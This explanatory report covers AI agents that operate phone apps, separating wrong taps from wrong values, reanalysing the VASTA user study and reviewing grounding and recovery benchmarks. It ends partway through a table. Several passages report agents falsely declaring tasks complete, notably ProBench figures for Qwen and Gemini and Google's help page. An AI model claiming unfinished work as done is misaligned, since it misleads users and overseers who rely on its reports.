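# AI agents that operate a phone: wrong taps, wrong values and when to ask the user

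## How a phone agent turns a request into taps

A phone agent is software that carries out a spoken or typed request by tapping, scrolling and typing on the screens of a phone's apps, as the owner would. Older voice assistants such as Siri instead call the service behind an app directly, so a programmer has to build the connection for each app. Li, Mitchell and Myers observed in *Demonstration + Natural Language* (2021) that developers had done this only for some of the most popular tasks in popular apps. A phone agent needs no such connection, because the app's screens already show everything a customer needs.

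Such agents now ship on ordinary phones. Google began rolling out Gemini task automation in March 2026, with six apps, according to *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026). In late November, *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) reported the feature on Pixel 10 and Pixel 11 phones and some recent Samsung models.

A phone agent can tap the wrong thing on the screen. It can also tap the right things but act on a wrong detail, such as ordering a large pizza for someone who wanted a small one. The request "order a small pepperoni pizza" shows where each error can occur.

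### From the sentence to the task

If the user speaks, software first turns the speech into text. If it transcribes "pepperoni" as "peperoncini", the agent will order the wrong pizza even if every later step works correctly.

The agent then has to work out the task and its parameters. A parameter is a part of a task that can vary, and a value is what fills it on one occasion. Here the task is to order a pizza, with the value "small" for the size and "pepperoni" for the topping. The app also requires a restaurant, a crust, an address and a number of pizzas, but the user gave no values for these.

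Some older systems handled this as a separate step, including VASTA, which Sereshkeh, Leung and colleagues (2019) built at Samsung. Such systems matched the sentence to a known task and then picked out the words that vary. Many current agents have no such step to inspect. They send the whole sentence to a model with a picture of the screen, and the size is visible only when the model taps "Small" or types the word into a search box.

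### Reading the screen

The agent has two sources of information about what is on the screen, a screenshot and the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is the structured list of screen elements and labels that the operating system gives to screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud for blind users. According to *MobiBench* (2025), software on Android can extract the tree as a text file that records how the elements nest, their attributes and which of them respond to touch. A user interface (UI) element is anything on the screen that a person can tap or fill in, such as a button, a list row or a text field. The tree's entry for a size button in the pizza app might give its type, its position and the text "Small".

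The first agents built on language models relied on the tree because those models took only text. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how one such agent, DroidBot-GPT, turned each visible element into an English sentence about what it could do. Another agent, AutoDroid, rewrote the tree as simplified web-page code, a format common in language models' training data.

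With a good tree, the agent can pick the entry labelled "Small" and let the software look up its position. But trees are often flawed. Developers may leave icons unlabelled, and some controls overlap in the tree or are missing from it. A screenshot shows what a person would see, including the unlabelled icon and the coloured ring around the size already chosen, but it doesn't list the controls' names or boundaries, so the model has to find the button in the picture itself. Grounding means finding the place on the screen that an instruction or intended action refers to.

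Some agents use both the tree and the screenshot, which *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) calls multimodal input. Others draw numbered marks over the elements in the screenshot, so that the model can answer with a number instead of a position. Still, some recent agents rely less on the tree and more on screenshots, and *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) attributes this partly to gaps in the tree. The framework in Google's *Android Computer Control* also uses screenshots to let a phone's built-in assistant operate other apps, and app makers do not have to change anything for it.

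### Tapping, checking and stopping

The agent then works in a loop. In Google's developer documentation, a program sends the model the request and a screenshot, and the model returns an action. The program performs the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. For the pizza order, the agent might use the first few rounds to open the delivery app, tap the search box, type a restaurant's name and tap a result.

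*Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (Schmid, 2026) describes a small set of actions, including taps, long presses, drags, typing, key presses and a few others. The model gives a tap as a point on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the screen size, and the program converts it to pixels. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 tall, a tap at x = 500, y = 300 lands 540 pixels from the left edge and 720 from the top. Newer Gemini models also attach a short statement of intent to the action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination."

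The agent also uses each new screenshot to check its last action. If the menu has opened, the agent can go on to the pizza, but if an advertisement has covered the menu, the agent has to close the advertisement first. Liu and colleagues describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At time *t* the phone and the task are in a state *S<sub>t</sub>*. The agent receives an observation *O<sub>t</sub>*, which covers only part of that state, and picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The phone then moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), because the same tap can have different results if the network stalls or a pop-up appears.

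Liu and colleagues also count the user's goal as part of the state. A new screenshot can show that the menu failed to open, but no screenshot of the menu can show that the user wanted a small pizza. That information is only in the user's request, so if the agent misread the request at the start, looking at the screen again may not correct the mistake.

The loop ends when the model marks the task as done, when the program reaches its step limit, or when the agent returns control to the user. Consumer products tend to return control before payment. When Siddiqui tried a restaurant order, Gemini filled the cart and left the payment to the user.

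### Where the two errors enter

An agent can tap the wrong element when it chooses where to tap. *ProBench*, a test of phone agents by Yang, Wang and colleagues, gives an example from Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on the home page of the Airbnb app. The model said it would click the search bar at the top, which was correct, but the coordinates it returned missed the bar. Every Airbnb task began there, so the model failed all of them.

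An agent can enter a wrong value because it misread the request earlier or because it made a mistake while typing. It may make no other mistakes in operating the app.

A missed tap and a wrong decision can leave the same item in the cart. Suppose an agent wrongly adds a medium pizza. It may have aimed for "Small" and hit the button next to it, or it may have decided on a medium and tapped "Medium" accurately. Better grounding would fix only the first error. To avoid the second, the agent needed to read the request more carefully or ask the user. An investigator can't tell which error occurred from the cart alone, because it doesn't record what the agent was aiming at. A statement of intent beside each tap helps, provided it accurately describes why the model acted.

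A wrong tap or a wrong value doesn't necessarily stop the run. If the agent taps empty space, the screen doesn't change, so the agent can notice and try again. But if it taps the neighbouring button, the order moves forward. If the agent orders the wrong size, the app still accepts the order and shows a confirmation page with the same layout and tick as for the right one. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists possible mistakes, including tapping the wrong button or item, putting the wrong quantity in the cart, and reporting that a task is done when it is not.

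### Recorded scripts and what replaced them

Phone automation is older than the models that now drive it. In programming by demonstration, a user performs a task once and the software then repeats it with changes. The simplest recorders replay the exact touches, so they fail when a button moves and can't vary the task, for example by ordering a different pizza. *SUGILITE* (Li et al., 2017) introduced an early phone system, of the same name, that could generalize from a single demonstration. It used Android's accessibility data to identify the elements the user touched, then compared their labels with the spoken request. If the user said "order a cup of iced cappuccino" and tapped a menu item labeled "Iced Cappuccino", SUGILITE treated the drink as a parameter and the other items in that menu as its possible values. A later request for a latte could then run the same script without a new demonstration.

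Inferring a rule from one demonstration can go wrong because the demonstration records what the user did but not why. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user taps one restaurant in a list. The user might have wanted the cheapest steakhouse, the place with the most reviews or the one with bonus points. Software that infers the wrong rule makes an error called parameter over-generalisation, which means acting on a value, or a rule for filling a parameter, that goes beyond what the user said or showed. SUGILITE addressed this by having the user explain the choice aloud.

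Vision-language models, which take in text and images together, removed the need for demonstrations. Recorded scripts needed frequent repair as apps changed their layouts, and they could not follow instructions that nobody had prepared them for. A model can choose each step from the current screen, even in an app that nobody has demonstrated to it. However, when a request doesn't specify the crust, SUGILITE could repeat the one from its recording, while a model without a demonstration has to get that choice from somewhere else.

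### What a success rate measures

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for judging each attempt. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass, so its meaning depends on the rule. Some benchmarks show the agent a recorded screen and a correct history of earlier steps, and judge only its next action. Others have the agent operate a working phone and judge the whole task. Scores from the two kinds are not comparable. For example, Li and colleagues counted 14 taps to order an iced cappuccino with skim milk in the Starbucks app. An agent that got each tap right 95 percent of the time, and never recovered from a mistake, would complete only about 49 percent of such orders.

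Judges of whole tasks have generally checked only the final screen. Yang and colleagues use the task "Buy the cheapest wireless mouse" to show why this can fail. A correct run searches for wireless mice, sorts them by price, picks the cheapest and buys it. A faulty run skips the sorting and picks a mouse roughly at random. Both end on a purchase page showing a wireless mouse, so both pass, even though the faulty run bought the wrong product. A judge could make the same mistake with the pizza order if it looks for a pepperoni pizza on the last page and the size does not appear there.

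ProBench therefore has two sorts of task. In 149 tasks, the final screen is enough to judge whether the agent succeeded, as when the user wants to see an account balance. In the other 68, the judge, which is an AI model, also receives a list of the elements the agent tapped. Software compiles this list by looking up each tap in the accessibility tree. The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 45.6 percent of the final-screen tasks and 27.9 percent of those where the steps counted. These scores are for 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of how well current ones perform. The gap between the scores also can't show how many bad purchases a final-screen check would miss, because the two sets contain different tasks and the second may be harder. When the judge had the list of taps, 89.7 percent of its verdicts were correct by human assessment.

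A single success rate also mixes failures that a user would notice with failures the user might miss. Yang and colleagues count a run as "uncompleted" if the agent never declares the task done within its 15 steps, and as a "failure" if the agent declares it done when it isn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model, had similar overall success rates of 40.1 and 36.9 percent. But false declarations made up 10 percent of Gemini's unsuccessful runs and 28.5 percent of Qwen's, or roughly 6 and 18 percent of all their runs. Qwen would therefore be about three times as likely as Gemini to tell a customer that a pizza order had gone through as requested when it had not.

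## A user study that counted both errors

In 2019 Sereshkeh and colleagues had ten people teach tasks to VASTA, a programming-by-demonstration system for Android phones, and then ask VASTA to repeat them. The researchers counted wrong UI elements and wrong values separately, and wrong values were far more common. VASTA's methods are now out of date, but it used separate programs to read the request and to find the buttons, so the researchers could usually tell which one had failed. That is much harder with a single model that does both.

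### Learning a task from one demonstration

A user began by speaking a request. If VASTA did not recognise the task, it asked the user to demonstrate it. The user then performed the task as usual and shook the phone to finish.

VASTA saved a screenshot at each touch, along with the touch's position, type and duration. It did not use the accessibility tree, which SUGILITE had relied on, because the researchers wanted it to work with unlabelled icons and with web pages inside apps. VASTA therefore had to work out what the user had touched from the screenshot and the touch's position. A screenshot taken just after a touch may already show the next screen. *Apparatus for vision and language-assisted smartphone task automation and method thereof* (Rezazadeh Sereshkeh, Leung and colleagues, 2021), Samsung's patent on the system, addresses this by having VASTA also record a video and use the last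 frame before the touch.

To identify the element, VASTA used an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around things in an image. The researchers trained it on about 52,000 screens from free Android apps. VASTA chose the most probable box containing the touch point, used text-recognition software to read any words inside, and saved the cropped picture and the words. When the user typed, VASTA stored the finished text, and when the user opened an app, it stored the app's name.

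When VASTA later ran the script, it had to find each element again, and it tried up to three methods in order:

1. It checked whether the saved picture appeared in the same place as before.
2. If not, it slid the picture across the whole screen and looked for an identical patch. This is called template matching, and it can find a button that has moved.
3. If that failed too, perhaps because an update had changed the button's appearance, VASTA boxed every element on the screen, read the text in each box and compared it with the saved text.

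VASTA compared texts by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. It scaled the result so that identical strings scored 1, and accepted the best match if it scored about 0.8 or higher, which allowed for a few misread letters. If the saved element had no text, the run stopped at this point. If the element was further down a list, VASTA swiped and searched again.

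### Picking out the new value

To reuse a script, VASTA had to recognise that a new request referred to a task it knew. It used a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. VASTA averaged the lists for all past requests for a task and measured how close the new request's list was to that average. The list for "Find nearest Chinese restaurants" would be close to the one for "Get me the closest Italian restaurants", so VASTA would choose the restaurant script.

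VASTA then had to identify which word had changed. For the first request, it compared the user's words with a demonstration. If the user said "Italian" and also typed it into a search box, VASTA treated that word as a parameter value. A later request came without a demonstration, so VASTA compared its grammar with that of the first. It scored each word of the old sentence against each word of the new one, giving credit for similar meaning and for the same dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical role, then chose the pairing with the highest total score. "Italian" and "Chinese" both describe "restaurants", so they should pair up, and "Chinese" becomes the new value.

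This method depended on the user's words matching the demonstration. In an example from Sereshkeh and colleagues, a user asks for Italian restaurants but searches for Korean ones while demonstrating. VASTA finds no word in common, so it treats the whole task as fixed and learns a script for finding Korean restaurants, without alerting the user to the mismatch.

### Sixty runs

The ten participants were aged 21 to 45, spoke fluent English and used smartphones regularly. Each watched a video of six tasks, demonstrated all six to VASTA, and then asked for each one again in different words. For three tasks, the researchers also told participants to change the values. In other tasks, between the demonstration and the run, the researchers moved a contact to a new position in a list or changed the whole design of an app they had built themselves.

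| Task | Steps | What changed before the second request | Values exactly right | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find Italian restaurants on Yelp, sorted by distance | 8 | Type of restaurant | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Take a photo and send it on WhatsApp | 6 | Contact's position | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Send a message on Slack | 7 | Message, channel's position | 3 of 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Send a message to a WhatsApp group | 5 | Group's position | 10 of 10 | 0 |
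| Order a pizza from Domino's | 11 | Size and type of pizza | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| Check a semester's grades | 7 | App's appearance | 10 of 10 | 0 |

Sereshkeh and colleagues report that 53 of the 60 runs succeeded. However, their text describes three failed Slack runs, while their table of results lists two. If the text is right, 52 runs succeeded and eight failed. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of error.

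VASTA identified every element correctly in 59 of the 60 scripts. In the other, a participant sorting restaurants on Yelp tapped "Distance" in a menu, but the touch was also close to the word "Rating", and the detector chose "Rating". The mistake happened while VASTA was learning the task, so each time the user ran the script, it would still have listed Italian restaurants but sorted them by rating instead of distance.

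The six tasks together required 31 taps on elements that VASTA had to identify this way, or about 310 taps across the ten participants, so one mistake is a low error rate, around 0.3 percent per tap. However, VASTA had an easier job than a current phone agent, because a person had already put a finger on the right element and the detector only had to work out which box the finger was in. An agent without a demonstration has to decide where to tap.

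VASTA got the values exactly right in 47 of the 60 requests, or 78 percent. This figure overstates how well VASTA found new values, because in half of the requests the participant had no instruction to change anything. Of the 30 requests that called for a new value, VASTA got 17 exactly right, or 57 percent. Ten of those 17 were Yelp requests, where the value was a type of restaurant. All 13 imperfect values came from the Slack and pizza tasks.

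Six of the 13 imperfect values still led to a successful run, so the success rate doesn't count them as errors. The news site VentureBeat reported that 53 of 60 values were exactly correct, but 53 was the number of successful runs.

### How the pizza and Slack requests went wrong

The pizza task had two parameters, size and type. In four of the ten requests, VASTA swapped them or combined them into one value. Sereshkeh and colleagues attribute these errors to the grammar. In "a large mushroom pizza", both adjectives describe "pizza", so their grammatical roles do not show which is the size. "Large" is closer in meaning to "small" than to "pepperoni", which should have helped, but this clue evidently did not always outweigh the others.

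In two more pizza requests the value was slightly wrong but close enough to the text on the right button for VASTA to find it. In the four failed runs the match was not close enough, partly because of the boxes saved during the demonstration. One participant had tapped the white space beside the name of a size, and the detector boxed the entire button, including the number of slices, the diameter and the calories. A short value such as "small" cannot score 0.8 against such a long string. For the type of pizza, the text-recognition software also mistook parts of the photographs for letters, which differed from one pizza to the next.

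The researchers did not count these boxes as element errors, which seems fair, since the participant had tapped the button. But this means the two counts are not fully separate. In the four failed pizza runs, a wrong value caused the failure and an untidy reading of the screen prevented recovery.

In the Slack task, participants dictated a message, and VASTA had to find where it began and ended. According to the paper's text, it failed in three requests, either missing some of the words or including many that did not belong. These requests were long or had several clauses, such as a polite request to use Slack to tell the team that the speaker was working from home. In four other requests VASTA made a smaller mistake, such as including an extra "that" at the start of "that I'm working from home today".

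Sereshkeh and colleagues count these four as successes and note that more than 90 percent of the characters were correct. A coworker would understand their example, but the share of correct characters is a poor measure of whether a message is safe to send. For example, dropping "not" and a space from "I will not be working from home this afternoon" leaves 91 percent of the 46 characters (including spaces) in place but reverses the meaning.

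### Why the errors were mostly extra words

The researchers had also tested the language software on its own, using 100 requests from ten participants, who each wrote one request for each of ten tasks. Many requests repeated the same values because every participant had received the same task descriptions. The researchers therefore made a second version of the set, changing the values so that no two requests shared them.

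For each pair of requests for the same task, the researchers marked the value in one and had VASTA find the value in the other. They counted an answer as an exact match only if it had precisely the right words, so "an Italian" was wrong if the value was "Italian". They also measured precision and recall, which give partial credit. Precision is the share of the words VASTA picked that belonged to the value, and recall is the share of the value's words that VASTA picked. "An Italian" has a precision of 50 percent, because one of its two words is right, and a recall of 100 percent, because it includes the whole value.

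| Requests | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As participants wrote them | 69% | 69% | 99% |
| With all values changed | 40% | 53% | 85% |

Recall is well above precision in both rows, so VASTA usually found the words it needed but also included extra ones. With the values changed, it picked roughly 1.6 words for each word that belonged to a value (0.85 divided by 0.53). The extra "that" in the Slack messages is a small example of this mistake, and so is a pizza size that includes the type of pizza. In the previous section's terms, this is parameter over-generalisation, because VASTA took a pattern from one sentence and applied it to words the user had not meant as part of the value.

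The second row better shows how useful the method was. When two requests contain the same value, the software can find it largely by looking for the same word again, and those matches counted as correct. But a user who wants the same pizza as last time hardly needs the software to find a value. When the value was new, VASTA found exactly the right words in two cases out of five.

### What VASTA asked the user about

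VASTA did have a rule for asking the user when it was unsure, but the rule covered only the choice of task. It used the similarity between a new request and the closest known task, with two thresholds:

- Above 0.7, VASTA ran the known task without asking.
- Between 0.6 and 0.7, it asked whether the user meant that task, and quoted an earlier request as an example.
- Below 0.6, it treated the request as a new task and offered to learn it.

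With these thresholds, VASTA sorted all 100 written requests into the right tasks and asked 17 questions. The researchers had picked the thresholds because they worked best on those same requests, which partly explains the perfect score. But VASTA also chose the right task in all 60 runs of the later study, with new participants and new wording. Its questions may have helped, but Sereshkeh and colleagues do not say how many it asked during those runs.

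VASTA never asked about a value. In the flowchart that Rezazadeh Sereshkeh and colleagues give in the patent, when a request contains a new value, the system writes it into the script and then runs the script. VASTA could therefore ask a user whether "Find nearest Chinese restaurants" was a restaurant search, which it was good at recognising, but would not ask whether "small pepperoni" was a size.

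A similar threshold for values would not have been hard to build, because the word-matching step already scored each pairing. It would have worked only if wrong values got lower scores, which nobody tested. The alternative was to ask the user to confirm every new value, which would have meant 30 questions in the 60 runs to catch 13 imperfect values, six of which did no harm to the task.

Sereshkeh and colleagues had some reason to be wary of asking users questions. They criticised SUGILITE for asking users to choose between objects in an app's internal structure when a tap was ambiguous, which is difficult for anyone who is not a developer. "Did you want a small pizza?" is much easier to answer. After the study, they wrote that the 13 cases show "the risk of generalizing utterance parameters without validating it with the user". They did not test a version of VASTA that checked values, so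 the study is evidence that the errors happened, but it does not measure how many a confirmation would have prevented.

Participants gave the statement "I feel that VASTA is safe to use" an average of 4.2 out of 5. The statement does not mention wrong orders or messages, and it is unclear whether participants had these in mind when they answered.

### Chosen values and typed values

The researchers added that the risk was higher for values written on screen elements than for values typed into a field, citing the four failed pizza orders. Four of the six imperfect pizza values led to failure, compared with three of the seven imperfect Slack values. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the numbers alone are weak evidence for the claim.

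The mechanism is more persuasive. To choose a pizza size, VASTA had to match the value to text on a button, so errors in the value and in reading the button could add up. To send a message, it only had to type the words, and the recipient could overlook a stray "that".

But typed values are in one way more dangerous than values chosen from a menu. A menu has limited options, so if VASTA looks for "pepperoni" among the sizes, it will probably find nothing and fail to finish, and the user will notice. A text field accepts whatever the software types, and a garbled message can go to the whole team. Sereshkeh and colleagues do not say whether the failed pizza runs got stuck or put the wrong pizza in the cart, so we can't tell from their results which kind of value causes more harm.

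The proposed remedy, which applies mainly to menus, is to combine computer vision with the app's own data on its screen elements, so that the software knows all the possible values of a parameter. With a list of the available sizes, the software could rule out "small pepperoni" as a size without asking the user, but no such list would help it decide where a Slack message begins.

### How far the numbers carry

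Ten participants is normal for this kind of research. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined every paper from the 2014 edition of a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found that the most common sample size was 12. But ten is too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If the ten pizza requests were a random sample, four failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 17 to 69 percent. The 60 runs are also less informative than 60 independent runs would be, because the same ten people produced all of them.

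The overall rates also depend heavily on the tasks. The researchers took the tasks from a survey of things people often do on their phones, but selected each one to test a particular ability, such as finding a contact that had moved. Only the pizza task had two values that the participant had to change. The success rate would probably have been lower with more tasks like it and higher with none.

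The results are hard to apply today mainly because language models have replaced methods like VASTA's, as Liu and colleagues describe. A model trained on many texts about pizza is unlikely to mistake "mushroom" for a size. The low rate of element errors also doesn't apply to current agents, which choose their own taps. *UIAnchor* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 31.5 percent of failures in two small open models to picking the wrong element.

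Demonstrations are still used, but in a different role. *UI-Mate* (2026) presents a Tencent desktop agent that breaks a recorded demonstration into subtasks and uses them as advice. The agent follows the recording where it fits and otherwise makes a new plan from the live screen. On 33 office tasks, one demonstration per task raised the share the agent fully completed from 17.2 to 35.4 percent. Each demonstration showed the same task the agent then had to perform, so the result shows that a recording can supply details missing from a request. It does not test replacing a demonstrated value with a new one, the step where VASTA failed most often.

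## Choosing the wrong element on the screen

VASTA picked the wrong element only once, "Rating" for "Distance", but a person showed it where to tap. A current phone agent has to decide which element to tap, find its position and send the tap before the screen changes. Each of these steps can go wrong, and better grounding fixes only some of the resulting errors.

### Three ways to tap the wrong thing

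An agent makes an element error when it has the right value but its action lands somewhere that does not carry out the step. This can happen in three ways:

- In a wrong choice, the agent aims at an element that does not carry out the step.
- In a miss, the agent aims at the right element, but the point it gives lies outside that element on the agent's own screenshot.
- In a stale tap, the point was on the right element in the screenshot, but the screen changed before the tap arrived.

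The position of a tap often isn't enough to tell whether the model missed the right element or chose the wrong one. *MedSPOT* (2026), a test on clinical software, counts a click as a near miss if it falls just outside the target's box or within about 3 percent of the screen's diagonal from the target's centre. It treats a near miss as a sign that the model knew the right element. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, 3 percent of the diagonal is 79 pixels. If the rows of a menu are 120 pixels tall, a click 79 pixels below the centre of "Small" lands 19 pixels inside the next row, "Medium". The model may have aimed at "Small" and missed, or it may have chosen "Medium".

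What a model writes can show whether it chose the wrong element or chose the right one and missed it. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) gives two examples of misses. In one, a model had to click "Notifications". It correctly wrote that the option was just below "Privacy and data" and above "Security and logins", but gave coordinates that did not match. In the other, a model had to click the link to the left of "Side effects". It named the correct link and then clicked one on the right.

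The software around the model can also cause misses, and a programmer can correct these faults without improving the model. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave coordinates for a shrunken copy of a very large screenshot, so its clicks landed far from the target until the researchers scaled the coordinates back up. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) found a similar problem in a desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, which always told its model that the screen measured 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, whatever its real size.

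Stale taps happen because the screen can change while the model is reasoning. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), most agents choose an action from a screenshot taken before or at the start of their reasoning, and they generally do not revise an unfinished decision if the screen changes. If a banner loads at the top of a delivery app while the agent is reasoning, every button below it may move down, and the agent may tap the wrong one.

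An agent's own taps can also make its screenshot out of date. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that worked out a four-tap sequence for deleting a list item and then repeated it five to nine times at the same positions. Each deletion moved the remaining rows up, so the agents were no longer tapping the rows they had seen.

An agent can choose the wrong element because it missed a message. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a page that briefly showed an instruction to click "Refresh" after an error. The message disappeared before the next screenshot, so the agent kept clicking "Login". It hit that button accurately every time, but it lacked the information to choose "Refresh".

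*ConClick* (2026) reports that, across 50 combinations of models and test sets, between 64 and 95 percent of wrong clicks hit another element instead of empty space. Random clicks would have done so less than half the time. More of the wrong clicks hit distant elements than neighbouring ones, which suggests that the model often chose the wrong element, although a scaling fault can also send a click far from its target. A click on the wrong element can still change the screen, so an agent can't rely on an unchanged screen to reveal its mistakes.

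### Hard cases

Two buttons with the same label are not always interchangeable. A shopping app might show "Checkout" at both the top and the bottom of the cart, and tapping either one is correct. But if a menu shows an "Add" button beside every pizza, each button adds a different pizza, so the agent has to read the nearby text to choose the right one.

Text on the screen can also mislead an agent. When *GUI-Primitives* asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to click the element above "Replace", the model ignored the word "above" and clicked "Replace" itself.

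When two names are nearly identical, how to classify the error depends on what the agent was looking for. Gu and colleagues give the example of an agent that pressed the file "2023_02_13_shy_king_copy.md" instead of "shy_king_copy.md". If the agent was looking for the shorter name and mistook the longer one for it, this is an element error. If it had decided that the user meant the longer name, it had the wrong value. The user loses the same file in both cases, but seeing the screen more clearly would help only in the first.

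Gu and colleagues include in the same group a case where an agent had to delete every row in a category but deleted only the first one visible. That tap was correct by the definition above, because the row had to be deleted, but the agent was wrong to stop there. Tapping the first match can also hide a wrong value. If a phone has two contacts called Anna and the agent messages the first, it has tapped accurately, but the user may have meant the other Anna.

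*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) describes a clear case of an agent choosing the wrong element. A user asked for the delivery status of the first order in a list, and the order had a "Track package" button. The agent instead tapped the shop's name because it assumed this would open the order's details. It had found the right order and tapped where it meant to, but it was wrong about what the shop's name would do.

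Sometimes the app is at fault when an agent chooses the wrong element. *TaskAudit* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for controls that fail people who use screen readers. Three of the researchers tried 475 interactions by hand on 54 screens from 14 Android apps and found faults in 78. In nine of these, the label was missing or did not match what the element did. For example, one app's search tab was labelled "explore". An agent that reads only the accessibility tree might pass over this tab and pick something else. That is still a wrong choice, but the remedy is to correct the label or let the agent see the screenshot.

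When the labels are good, an agent can do well without seeing the screen. Zhong and colleagues had agents carry out 299 short tasks using only a screen reader's output, on screens where the researchers had found no apparent faults. The agents completed 287 of them, or 96 percent. Seven of the 12 failures came from incomplete task descriptions and five from content that refreshed before the agent acted, so none came from choosing the wrong element. But each task involved one element on one screen, so the agents did not have to plan a route through an app.

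### How accurately models tap a named element

The usual test of grounding shows a model one screenshot and an instruction that refers to one element. The model passes if it clicks inside a box people drew around that element. A common version, ScreenSpot-v2, has 1,272 instructions for phones, desktop computers and websites, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026).

Scores on its phone screens are now high. *GUI-Lens* (2026) reached 98.3 percent for text elements and 94.8 percent for icons by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 look at progressively smaller crops of the screenshot. Icons are harder for smaller models. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports 98.6 percent for text but only 84.8 percent for icons with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025. A still smaller model in *GUI-C²* (2026) scored 88.2 percent on phone screens overall. Across phones, desktops and websites together,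 *GroundAnything* (2026) reached 95.6 percent and reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, did better.

If an order takes 14 taps and the agent can't recover from mistakes, an agent that gets 98.3 percent of taps right would finish 79 percent of orders, and one that gets 94.8 percent right would finish 47 percent.

Some of the remaining clicks counted as errors would have worked, but the test accepts clicks in only one box. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) checked what rejected clicks would have done. Some had hit a second control with the same function, or a part of the right control that lay outside the box. In the groups that included the stronger models, about 21 percent of rejected clicks would have had the right effect (uncertainty range 13 to 32 percent). In the groups with only the weakest models, the share was about 3 percent. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent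 errors comes from the way the test marks clicks.

These scores mainly measure whether a model can find an element that someone has described to it. They leave out stale taps, because the screenshot never changes, and most wrong choices. In the delivery case, the instruction in a grounding test would be to click "Track package", whereas the user asked only for the status of an order.

### The same request on different people's phones

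Two people using the same app see the same buttons but different chats, songs and orders. Park and colleagues tested whether these differences affect an agent's success. They created ten simulated users and, for each one, filled ten apps, including versions of Spotify, Reddit and WeChat, with content that matched the user's interests. They gave six agents the same 30 kinds of task for every user, such as opening a post or playing a recent song.

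Each task came in four versions. The item to find was either shared, meaning the researchers had added it to everyone's app, or personal, meaning it came from the user's own content. The instruction either named the item or described it. For example, one instruction gave the full title of a post about flowers for a fashion project, and another asked for "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". In total, there were 120 tasks per user and 1,200 per agent.

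On average, the agents completed 50.0 percent of the tasks. They completed 59.3 percent when the instruction named the item and 40.7 percent when it described the item. They completed 53.5 percent of tasks with shared items and 46.6 percent with personal ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Agents often completed a task for some users but failed for others. MAI-UI, one of the better agents, completed 53.4 percent of tasks overall, but it succeeded for all ten users in only 25.8 percent of the task versions. For the other agents, this share was between 16.7 and 22.5 percent. A developer who tried a task on only one phone could easily miss that it would fail for some other users.

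There is less evidence that some users were worse off in general. Users' average success ranged from 43.8 to 53.1 percent. On shared items, where the request was identical for everyone, the best and worst users differed by 6.9 points. With 360 runs per user, chance alone could produce a gap of about that size among ten people.

Park and colleagues also divided tasks into smaller goals and compared screens with personal content to screens that looked the same for everyone. All six agents did worse on the personal screens, by 7 to 15 points. However, the tasks on the two kinds of screen also differed. The agent often had to find an item in a long list on a personal screen, which would be harder whoever owned the phone than tapping a fixed menu button, as it often did on the other screens. It is fairer to compare shared and personal items within the personal screens. There, the share of goals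 the agents reached was 9 to 22 points lower for personal items. These items appeared among others chosen to match the same user's interests, so there were probably more similar ones to confuse them with.

When agents failed on these screens, they often opened the wrong item. This happened more before the right item had come into view than after. In one run, an agent had the exact title of a Reddit post but opened a post with a similar title. The correct post was not yet on the screen, so the agent needed to compare the full title and keep scrolling, and more accurate tapping would not have helped. In another run, the agent chose the wrong video on Bilibili, a video app, although the right one was visible in the same list.

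In recordings from 83 real phone users, Park and colleagues also found that agents did about 5 to 6 points worse on screens with content unique to one user, depending on which screens were counted. The tasks and apps differed as well, so personal content may not be the cause. The scoring was also lenient. A tap counted as correct if it was within 14 percent of the screen's diagonal from the recorded one, which is 368 pixels on a 1,080 by 2,400 screen, so many taps on a neighbouring button would have passed.

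Training can reduce the problem. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on correct demonstrations, then rewarded it for reaching its goals on different users' screens. The second stage raised overall success from 55.1 to 64.5 percent, and the share of tasks completed for all ten users from 20.0 to 27.5 percent. The model had not trained on these users' phones, but the researchers chose its training tasks using earlier results from those phones, so the gain may be smaller for other users. All the agents in the study were open models of modest size, and the most capable current models may do better.

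### Recovering from a wrong tap

A wrong tap does less damage if the agent notices it and goes back. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced GUI-RobustEval to test whether agents can do this. They collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on desktop tasks. Experts found the step that caused each failure, labelled the type of error and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. In 1,216 cases, the test replays a run up to the error, sometimes adds one, three or five of the steps that followed, and then hands control to the agent under test.

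Three of the 11 error types concern the thing the agent acted on:

| Type of error | Definition | Times labelled | Tasks completed after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect UI element | Used the wrong button or menu item although the right one was available | 64 | 43.1% |
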